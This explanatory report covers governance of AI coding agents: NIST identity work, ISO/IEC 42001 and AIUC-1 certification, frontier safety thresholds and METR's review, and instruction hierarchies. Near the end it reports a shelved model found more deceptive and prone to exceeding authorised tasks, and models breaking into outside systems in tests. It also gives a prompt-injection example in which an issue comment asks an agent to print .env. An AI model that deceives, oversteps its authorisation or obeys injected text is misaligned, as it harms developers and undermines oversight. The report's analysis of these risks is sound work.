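The work on protocols overlaps most with the developers' institutions, since the Agentic AI Foundation oversees both AGENTS.md and the Model Context Protocol. But NIST is concerned with the connections, and none of the initiative's three lines of work covers the contents of instruction files.

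The initiative also has commercial and national aims, as NIST wants agents "widely adopted with confidence" and speaks of cementing US dominance in the technology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's current duties, which include helping industry to develop voluntary standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Given these duties, the centre may produce useful security guidance but is unlikely to issue binding rules on what a coding agent may do.

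### What NIST had finished by December 2026

The centre's new name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For the same reason, NIST's project formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems now has a page titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST has not changed its older documents.

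The overlays are behind schedule. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a five-volume series, with drafts of the first two volumes due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. In early December, the project page still had only an annotated outline of the volume on predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. NIST planned to make the volume on agents the last of the five and hoped to finish the series in 2027.

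Work on identity has moved further, but it has not produced a guide either. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November. The session's description still called the project "planned".

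 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists a summary of those comments and an online resource hub, and still invites feedback.

Three other publications from the autumn deal with agents or with AI incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people. The report leaves how to divide responsibility among model developers, deployers and users as future work. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents.

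| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Final since January 2023, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile | Final since July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A | Final |
| Control overlays for agents | No draft on the project page |
| Agent identity and authorization paper | Draft from February 2026, with no practice guide yet |
| Incident practices for training and evaluation | Published October 2026 |
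| Incident workshop report | Published November 2026 |
| Catalogue of attacks | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 |

In December 2026, a company that wanted NIST's advice on setting up a coding agent had to combine general guidance with drafts and blog posts.

### An agent with its developer's credentials

Suppose a programmer at the bank starts Claude Code on a work laptop. Unless the bank has set it up differently, the agent's commands run under the programmer's account and can use the logins saved there. If the agent changes a setting on a live payments server, the server's log shows the programmer's name. An auditor reading the log can't tell whether the programmer made the change, approved it, or was away when the agent made it.

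NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, treats letting an agent use its developer's account as a new form of an old mistake, password sharing. Security staff have always told people not to share passwords because sharing makes it impossible to establish who did what. The agent also gets all of the developer's access. The developer may need twenty systems over a year, while an agent fixing a login problem needs only one repository and a test database.

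Separate identities are useful even if the programmer is responsible for what the agent does, as the human submitter is for every patch under the Linux kernel's policy. The bank could give the agent narrower access than the programmer has, and could cut off a misbehaving agent without locking the programmer out. An investigator could also find all the agent's actions without having to separate them from the programmer's.

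Booth and colleagues list five areas that a project might explore. Applied to the bank, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Identification.** The bank registers the agent under an identity of its own. SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, is one candidate for this.
2. **Delegation.** The access system links that identity to the programmer who started the agent, so that the bank knows on whose behalf it acts.
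3. **Authorization.** The agent receives a token, a piece of data that grants access, through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access. The token might allow changes to one repository for one hour.
4. **Logging.** The server records the agent's identity with each action, and the link leads back to the programmer.
5. **Data tracking.** The system keeps a record of where the agent's instructions and data came from. If a command can be traced to text in a stranger's bug report, the bank can treat it as riskier than one the programmer typed.

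Identifying an agent has to go together with recording who delegated authority to it. If the agent had its own account with no link to the programmer, the programmer could have it open a pull request and then approve the change. This would satisfy a branch protection rule that requires a second person's approval, even though only one person was involved.

The paper proposes areas to explore and leaves most of the design open, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is difficult even in the login fix, because nobody knows at the start whether the cause is in the login page, the session code or the database. If the bank grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, but if it grants enough for every possible cause, the agent has nearly as much access as before.

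Companies can already adopt part of the solution. NIST's post recommends short-lived tokens that work only for a narrow purpose, and notes that standards for them exist. It also warns about bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An extension called DPoP makes the program prove, with each request, that it holds a secret key tied to the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

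Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies answering NIST's separate request for information on agent security broadly agree that its existing digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the companies it names, including Okta, sell identity or security services, so they have a commercial interest in agents needing identities. They may still be right, and the accountability problem exists regardless of their interest.

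The planned project would help a bank more than it would help a volunteer open-source maintainer. Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to enterprises, which can control both the agents and the systems those agents reach, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The exclusion covers a stranger's agent that submits a pull request to an open-source project.

### What a project's files can do about identity

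A project's files can reduce the risk from an agent using the programmer's credentials, but they can't give the agent its own identity. AGENTS.md can include an instruction to use a particular test account, but the model may not follow it. A deny rule can stop Claude Code from opening the file that holds a cloud key or from running `git push`. But if the harness allows the push, git uses the login saved on the laptop, and the server records the push under the programmer's name.

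The disclosure lines that some projects require are only text, although they look more like identification. Yang and colleagues found that an agent may sign with the wrong name. A server that authenticated the agent would not have to rely on the name the agent gave.

For now, the practical measure is to keep the developer's credentials away from the agent. NIST's post suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. The bank could leave the developer's saved logins out of the container and give the agent one token with access to a single repository. Instructions in the repository could explain the setup, but the hosting platform would issue the token and enforce its limits.

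Even a perfect identity system would not settle every question about what an agent should do. One reader commented under the post that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. In the earlier `npm publish` example, an agent with its own identity, a valid token and permission to publish can still publish on the wrong day, even though the log will correctly identify the agent.

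### Durable guidance that names no action to block

The best argument for the AI RMF's generality is that the framework can apply to tools that came later. NIST published it two years before Claude Code's first pull requests in the AIDev dataset, yet its subcategory on keeping an inventory applies to Claude Code unchanged. A framework written around the tools of early 2023 would have been mostly about chatbots. More specific rules, such as permission files and projects' AI policies, need revising much sooner.

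One objection to NIST's framework is that it doesn't specify any actions to block. A bank could work towards all 72 outcomes and still have no setting that stops an agent from publishing a package or deleting a table. Someone has to turn "human oversight" into a list of restricted commands, and that person may be a programmer who has never read the framework. If the list is poor, the framework gives an auditor little basis for objecting, because the bank has defined, assessed and documented a process.

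This objection is unfair to the AI RMF alone, since NIST never meant the framework to serve as a settings file, but it has more force against NIST's guidance as a whole. The SP 800-53 control on least privilege names no products and is still specific enough to check, so the wish to write durable guidance doesn't explain why there is still nothing comparable for agents. The overlay for agents could fill that gap, but NIST put it last in the series.

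More guidance may also have a limited effect on developers in a hurry. In another comment under the August post, the security company Atsign argues that people hand their credentials to agents because it is the fastest way to get an agent working, and that the solution is to make the safe option the easiest one. Atsign sells such an option, but NIST makes nearly the same point about consumers, for whom the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". The companies that make the harnesses are well placed to do this. If Claude Code or Codex started each session with its own limited identity, sharing a personal login would take extra effort, and most programmers would probably not bother.

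## ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

Independent auditors check organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST does not check whether organisations follow its framework. A company that passes the audit can show its certificate to customers, but what they learn from it depends on what the auditor looked at.

ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system standard that helps organisations manage AI risks "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A management system standard sets requirements for the organisation, whereas a product standard sets them for the product itself. To test a bicycle helmet against a product standard, a laboratory hits it and measures how much force gets through. An auditor using a management system standard would instead ask the helmet's manufacturer how it chooses materials, handles complaints and corrects mistakes. An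 auditor could therefore certify a software company under ISO/IEC 42001 without watching its coding agent work.

### The clauses and the controls

ISO sells the 51-page text for 225 Swiss francs. ISO's (2023) free preview includes the requirements only up to impact assessment, in clause 6. People who haven't bought the standard have to learn about the later clauses and most of the individual controls from its contents list and from public summaries, such as *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* by the audit firm Sensiba. The last four rows of this table are based on these sources.

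| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out what affects its use of AI and whose requirements matter, then set the scope of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management issue an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide competent staff and keep the necessary documents |
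| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet a requirement and stop them from recurring |

Annex A lists reference controls, and Annex B explains how to implement them. According to public summaries, there are 38 controls, on subjects such as data, suppliers, event logs and the responsible use of AI systems. A company must compare the controls it has chosen with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It can leave out an Annex A control if it gives a reason, and it can add its own.

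The standard defines a control broadly, as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and counts policies and practices as well as devices. A line in AGENTS.md or a deny rule in a settings file can therefore be a control. A note to the definition states that controls may not always have the intended effect, but the company must plan how to evaluate whether its measures work. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code followed a trivial instruction in about two-thirds of functions, so a company that honestly evaluated a written ban on touching customer data would probably decide that it needed a firmer control.

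### One software company's route to a certificate

Suppose a company sells invoicing software that includes an AI assistant for customers. Its programmers write the software with Claude Code. A large customer asks whether the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the company decides to get one.

The company first sets the scope, which can be as small as a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. If the company includes all the AI it develops or uses, the auditor can ask about Claude Code. If it includes only the team that runs the customer assistant, the auditor has little reason to open the programmers' instruction files or settings. A narrow scope can be legitimate, since customers may care most about the assistant that reads their invoices. This example assumes the company chooses the wide scope.

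The company then assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and estimates the consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its likelihood. One risk might be that Claude Code deletes invoices from the live database. The permission settings are useful evidence because they show whether a deny rule or a sandbox would help prevent this. But the company could estimate the likelihood in a meeting without checking the settings, and nothing in the free preview specifically requires it to check them.

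The company also needs a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on this, but the company can use another method. The standard's contents list, in the preview from ISO (2025), includes thresholds for sensitive uses, system failures, approval and later review, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) mentions a template for the assessment. For the deleted invoices, the assessment would have to consider customers who can no longer bill anyone. An instruction file could help show what the programmers intend the agent to do. However, the company may well concentrate on the customer assistant, which deals with the public directly, and write only a line or two about the coding agent.

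The company then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding controls. This document largely determines which of the developers' rules the auditor examines. If it lists "coding agents cannot reach live systems", the permission settings and sandbox configuration become evidence. If it lists "a second programmer reviews every change", the auditor will want the pull request records and may never ask about the settings. AGENTS.md matters if the company names it as a control, for example as the place where it tells agents how to handle credentials. Finally, the designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

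The company also has to audit itself. An internal auditor could take twenty merged pull requests and check that a second person approved each one, or compare the settings on several laptops with the official version. The internal audit is the best chance to find a programmer who has switched off the permission checks, because an internal auditor can easily open the session records on the machines. But the company writes the audit programme, which determines whether anyone opens them.

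#### The external audit

The certification body's auditors first examine the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then check that it does what the documents describe. In this second stage, they may ask to see review records and settings for the controls in the statement of applicability. The company doesn't need a long record of operating its controls. AIQI Consortium notes that even a business not yet fully operational may be able to get a certificate if it can show that suitable procedures and policies are in place.

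ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. The text previewed by ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team must also understand software development. These auditors should be able to read a permission file, but their AI experience need not involve coding agents and could be in a field such as image recognition.

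Auditors may not get to read a company's rules files for coding agents. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client needs to withhold any confidential information. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code as one example. The audit can go ahead only if the certification body decides that it can audit the management system adequately without that information. Shared instruction and settings files are in the repository with the source code, so a company that withholds the repository may also withhold its agent rules, unless it gives the auditors copies of those files.

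If the company passes, its certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability used for the decision. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. A customer who wants to know what the certificate covers should therefore ask for the scope and that version of the statement.

The certification body normally returns once a year for a surveillance audit, but coding agents change much faster than that. Suppose the invoicing company's statement relied on programmers approving each command. When auto mode became the usual starting mode in Claude Code, the company would have had to notice the update and change either the settings or the statement. The standard has a clause on planning changes, but an update that installs automatically on every laptop is easy to miss. A surveillance auditor would find the mismatch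 only by checking current settings or records.

Detailed logs would make such mismatches easier to find. Endor Labs, a security company, advertises a searchable record of every shell command, file access and tool call by a company's coding agents, for certification bodies to review. Such a record is useful evidence, but a certified company may not keep one. The requirements in the standard's free preview include records of how a company assesses and treats its risks, which it can produce without recording individual commands.

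### Who holds certificates, and for what

Augment Code, which makes coding tools, announced its certificate in May 2025. In *Augment Code achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system*, McLachlan (2025), the company's head of security, says the management system governs how the company develops, deploys, monitors and manages its AI coding features. McLachlan also tells customers that the certification requires specific controls on how the company processes and stores their data. Under the standard, each company selects its own controls and justifies the selection, so the standard supports this claim less strongly than the wording suggests. A customer would have to look for those controls in Augment Code's statement of applicability.

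Cursor added ISO/IEC 42001 to its published list of certifications on 27 August 2026, according to *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms. Cursor's *Security* page offers the certificate on request but doesn't state its scope.

Other companies name particular products. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as the services its certificate covers. Both are office assistants, so a programmer can't learn anything about GitHub Copilot from that certificate. Salesforce's auditors certified the management system behind three products, but the company announced the certificate as one "for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI", which sounds like an approval of the products themselves.

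Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The article refers readers elsewhere for consumer plans, including for people who use Claude Code on those plans. A volunteer with a personal subscription would have to check the certificate's scope to see whether it covers their use. OpenAI's July list, *Product compliance status* (2026), shows three audit programmes for its enterprise products, none of them ISO/IEC 42001.

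A vendor's certificate also doesn't cover its customers. If the invoicing company buys Cursor, Cursor's auditor has examined how Cursor manages AI but has no reason to know which commands the invoicing company lets its agents run.

### A certified company with unrestricted agents

Suppose every programmer at the invoicing company starts Claude Code in the mode that bypasses permissions. The company could still hold a valid certificate.

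Most simply, the certificate's scope may leave out the coding agents. Even if they are in scope, the company might rely on controls other than permission prompts and deny lists. If each agent runs in a container with access to one repository and no credentials for live systems, permission prompts add little. Running an agent this way may well be safer than running it on a laptop with a careful deny list and a saved login to the production database.

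The worrying case is a company that has no such container and has accepted the risk. The standard requires the designated managers to approve the remaining risk, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor could object that the assessment ignored the harm to customers or contradicts those criteria, but would find it much harder to object that the managers are willing to take too much risk.

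The company would be violating the standard if it had committed to permission limits in its statement of applicability, or if it had included the agents in the scope and never assessed them. It might still keep its certificate for a while, because auditors check samples and may not look at how a programmer starts Claude Code.

A certificate is arguably a weak guarantee, but it has some value. If an agent deletes the invoices, a certified company should have a record of who assessed that risk and who accepted it, while an uncertified company may find that nobody considered it. The certificate doesn't show what the agents can do today, so a customer who wants to know that should ask the company about its programmers' permission modes and credentials.

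### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a private standard, comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing the product. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Testers put the agent through hostile scenarios, and an audit firm separately reviews the vendor's controls.

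Cursor obtained its AIUC-1 certificate before it announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes two rounds of testing with several thousand scenarios. The evaluators tested how Cursor's agents responded to requests for insecure code and whether they would run unsafe commands or delete data. The tests included rules, hooks and Auto-review, a feature that evaluates risky commands before they run. These tests are far more relevant to someone choosing a coding agent than a review of the vendor's policies.

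The testers used what Moras calls "a representative enterprise configuration", so the result applies to agents with similar settings. If the invoicing company switches Auto-review off and writes no hooks, it is using a configuration they didn't test. Moras says the full report, with the scope and detailed results, is available through Cursor's trust portal. The public post gives no failure rates, so "passed" could mean that every scenario went well or that most did.

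The two schemes also differ in who does what:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Committee of two international standards organisations | AIUC |
| Subject of the certificate | An organisation's management of AI | An agent and the controls around it |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Advice to the client | The certification body may not give it | AIUC helps to close gaps before the test |
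| Tests of the agent's behaviour | Depend on the company's own controls | At least quarterly |

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and its certificate makes an agent eligible for that insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would pay for losses caused by the agents they certify. That argument is reasonable if AIUC bears a large share of those losses, but it is weaker for certified companies that buy no insurance from AIUC.

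ISO certification is also subject to commercial pressure. The client chooses and pays the certification body, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Still, ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid AIUC's practice of testing agents after helping their vendors prepare. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, explains that AIUC's team works with the client to fix gaps and then runs the technical tests, while Schellman acts only as an independent assessor.

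AIUC's backers also have interests in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the company raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. This is a reason to want outside scrutiny of any certificate AIUC issues to Anthropic or its competitors, though it doesn't show that AIUC favours anyone.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered, request the latest quarterly results, and check whether the vendor also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Looking for both certificates is sound advice, because a vendor can have a well-tested agent but no orderly way of handling incidents.

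### Whether certification changes practice

The announcements from Augment Code and Cursor do not show whether certification changed how either company works. McLachlan mainly claims that customers' security reviews go faster, which helps sales but does not depend on safer agents. Moras reports two rounds of tests. Comparing them could have shown what Cursor improved, but the post describes only the overall result.

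AIUC's practice of closing gaps before the test suggests that some vendors change something to qualify. To measure how much they change, a researcher could count how often a company's agents ran risky commands without approval, before and after certification, and compare the change with that of similar companies that never applied. Comparing certified companies with all others would not be enough, because companies that already manage their agents well may be the most likely to seek a certificate.

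## The AI companies' own frameworks

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, whichever models it uses. The companies that train the models have written their own rules in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework governs whether a company trains or releases a model, and with which safeguards. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, sets out how the model should act in use, including whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. A volunteer working on a login bug may never notice the safety framework, but the behaviour document matters as soon as they ask the agent for something that the project's AGENTS.md forbids.

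### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies use such thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in biology or chemistry requires security controls and, if OpenAI releases it to the public, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

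Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

The tests don't always give a clear result. OpenAI had rated the cyber capabilities of earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. After later tests and expert assessments, it said it could not rule out Critical capability. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need.

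### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The most closely watched threshold in late 2026 concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) explains that such acceleration could make all the other dangerous capabilities develop very quickly. Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons likely related to automated research.

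For the second route, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

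Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would then bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

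- Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of work has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
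- Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Each step depends on a simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The February version of the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress itself, and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. But if Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic would have met the productivity threshold considerably earlier than the one based on the pace of progress.

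#### The November statement

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had warned in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

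The day before the November statement, Anthropic had published a report concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Relying on expectations also has a practical advantage, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and according to Zinner, the prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

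Under the policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and stronger internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic would publish progress reports, subject to outside review.

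Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the policy commits it to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise a pause is optional. The policy also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them on its own.

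The wording on outside review also leaves a gap. The policy requires a full review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would keep readers from judging its conclusions. It defines "highly capable" as crossing the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has decided that the company met the threshold but its newest model did not, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Its separate plan to have the reports reviewed would still stand.

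### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just investigated the same question from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

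METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark results into one score. The estimates vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
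| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and that the results may not carry over to messier real-world work.

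The best estimate is 1.9, but the interval is too wide to settle whether progress has doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed.

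That review also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was technically accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close Anthropic was to the twofold threshold.

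METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with released models either. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument untenable.

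In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. An outside reviewer with this much access can find weak arguments and publish its criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

### What a threshold means for one repository

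None of the measures on Anthropic's list changes which commands Claude Code runs for a customer. If the volunteer's settings allowed `npm publish` on 9 November, they still allowed it on 11 November. The "eyes on everything" logs cover Anthropic's own AI development, so they give the bank no record of its programmers' sessions. Anthropic's plan for itself resembles the session log the bank's auditor would like, except that a second AI would also read Anthropic's logs.

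Thresholds for other dangers can affect customers more directly. Under its policy on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous requests and exempts some trusted users. A programmer who writes software for a biology laboratory could have a legitimate request blocked, and could not unblock it with a line in CLAUDE.md or an allow rule in a settings file. A framework can also delay a model or keep it off the market, so that developers have to keep using an older one.

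The frameworks don't cover ordinary accidents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A coding agent that deletes an invoicing company's database would seriously disrupt the business and might destroy it, without coming near any of the frameworks' thresholds.

### Where an instruction file ranks

OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicting instructions through a "chain of command". OpenAI says every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should put the letter and spirit of higher-level instructions first. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to the December 2025 edition, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. Root rules are OpenAI's fixed limits. "Developer" means whoever builds a product on the model, not any programmer who uses it. *On OpenAI's Model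 Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, also lists a lower level of default guidelines. Below that is untrusted data, and by default the model does not follow instructions in it.

Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build on Claude), then users. This ranking is looser than OpenAI's because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not as commands.

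An instruction file's priority depends largely on how the harness delivers it. Claude Code and Codex both deliver it as user input, so it ranks below the AI company's and the operator's rules but above text the agent comes across while working. The file's author doesn't affect this, so a file by a careful Linux Foundation maintainer has the same priority as one in a stranger's newly downloaded repository.

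#### A rule that contradicts the request

Suppose the web application's AGENTS.md forbids new dependencies, meaning outside packages that the project relies on, and the volunteer tells the agent to fix the login bug by adding a particular package. The rule and the request both come from the user's side, so rank doesn't settle the conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says that an explicit instruction then overrides an implicit one and, if both are explicit, the later one overrides the earlier one. Here both are explicit and the request is later, so the agent should add the package. The AGENTS.md format's site also says that a user's explicit prompt overrides the file.

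A helpful agent would also warn the volunteer about the rule. But the maintainers can't count on an agent to follow AGENTS.md over its user's instructions, so their first real chance to enforce the rule is when they review the pull request.

The answer changes if the same words reach the model by another route:

| Where the rule appears | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| In the operator's or developer's instructions | Follow the rule and tell the user that it can't add the package |
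| In AGENTS.md, loaded at the start | Follow the user's later request, ideally with a warning |
| In CONTRIBUTING.md, which the agent opens during the task | Treat the rule as information about what the project will accept |
| In a comment that a stranger left on the issue | Give it no authority, though it may be a useful clue |

The third row matters for the contribution policies in the earlier survey. A policy that the agent finds has no authority of its own, but the agent should report it because the volunteer presumably wants the maintainers to accept the fix. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an instruction in an issue comment to print the contents of `.env`, because nothing suggests that the volunteer wants that.

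This ranking may also help explain why the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests disclosed AI use far more readily than they refused to contribute. An agent can disclose AI use while fixing a bug as requested, but refusing to contribute would conflict with the request. Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns training, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. The ranking also doesn't explain why quoting the rule on running checks had no effect.

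The ranking is a training aim, as is OpenAI's request that models carefully control real-world side effects when they fill in details the user left out. A model may fail to follow either in a particular session, so a behaviour document is more like an instruction file than a permission rule.

### A release stopped over behaviour

A company can decide not to release a model because of how it behaves. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

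Maintainers worry that an agent with access to live systems will go beyond its authorised tasks, and the risk was a practical one after several companies' models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that year. By shelving a model that had trouble staying within authorised tasks, OpenAI protected all developers' repositories from this fault. If it had released the model, thousands of developers could have written their own deny rules, but many would have left something out.

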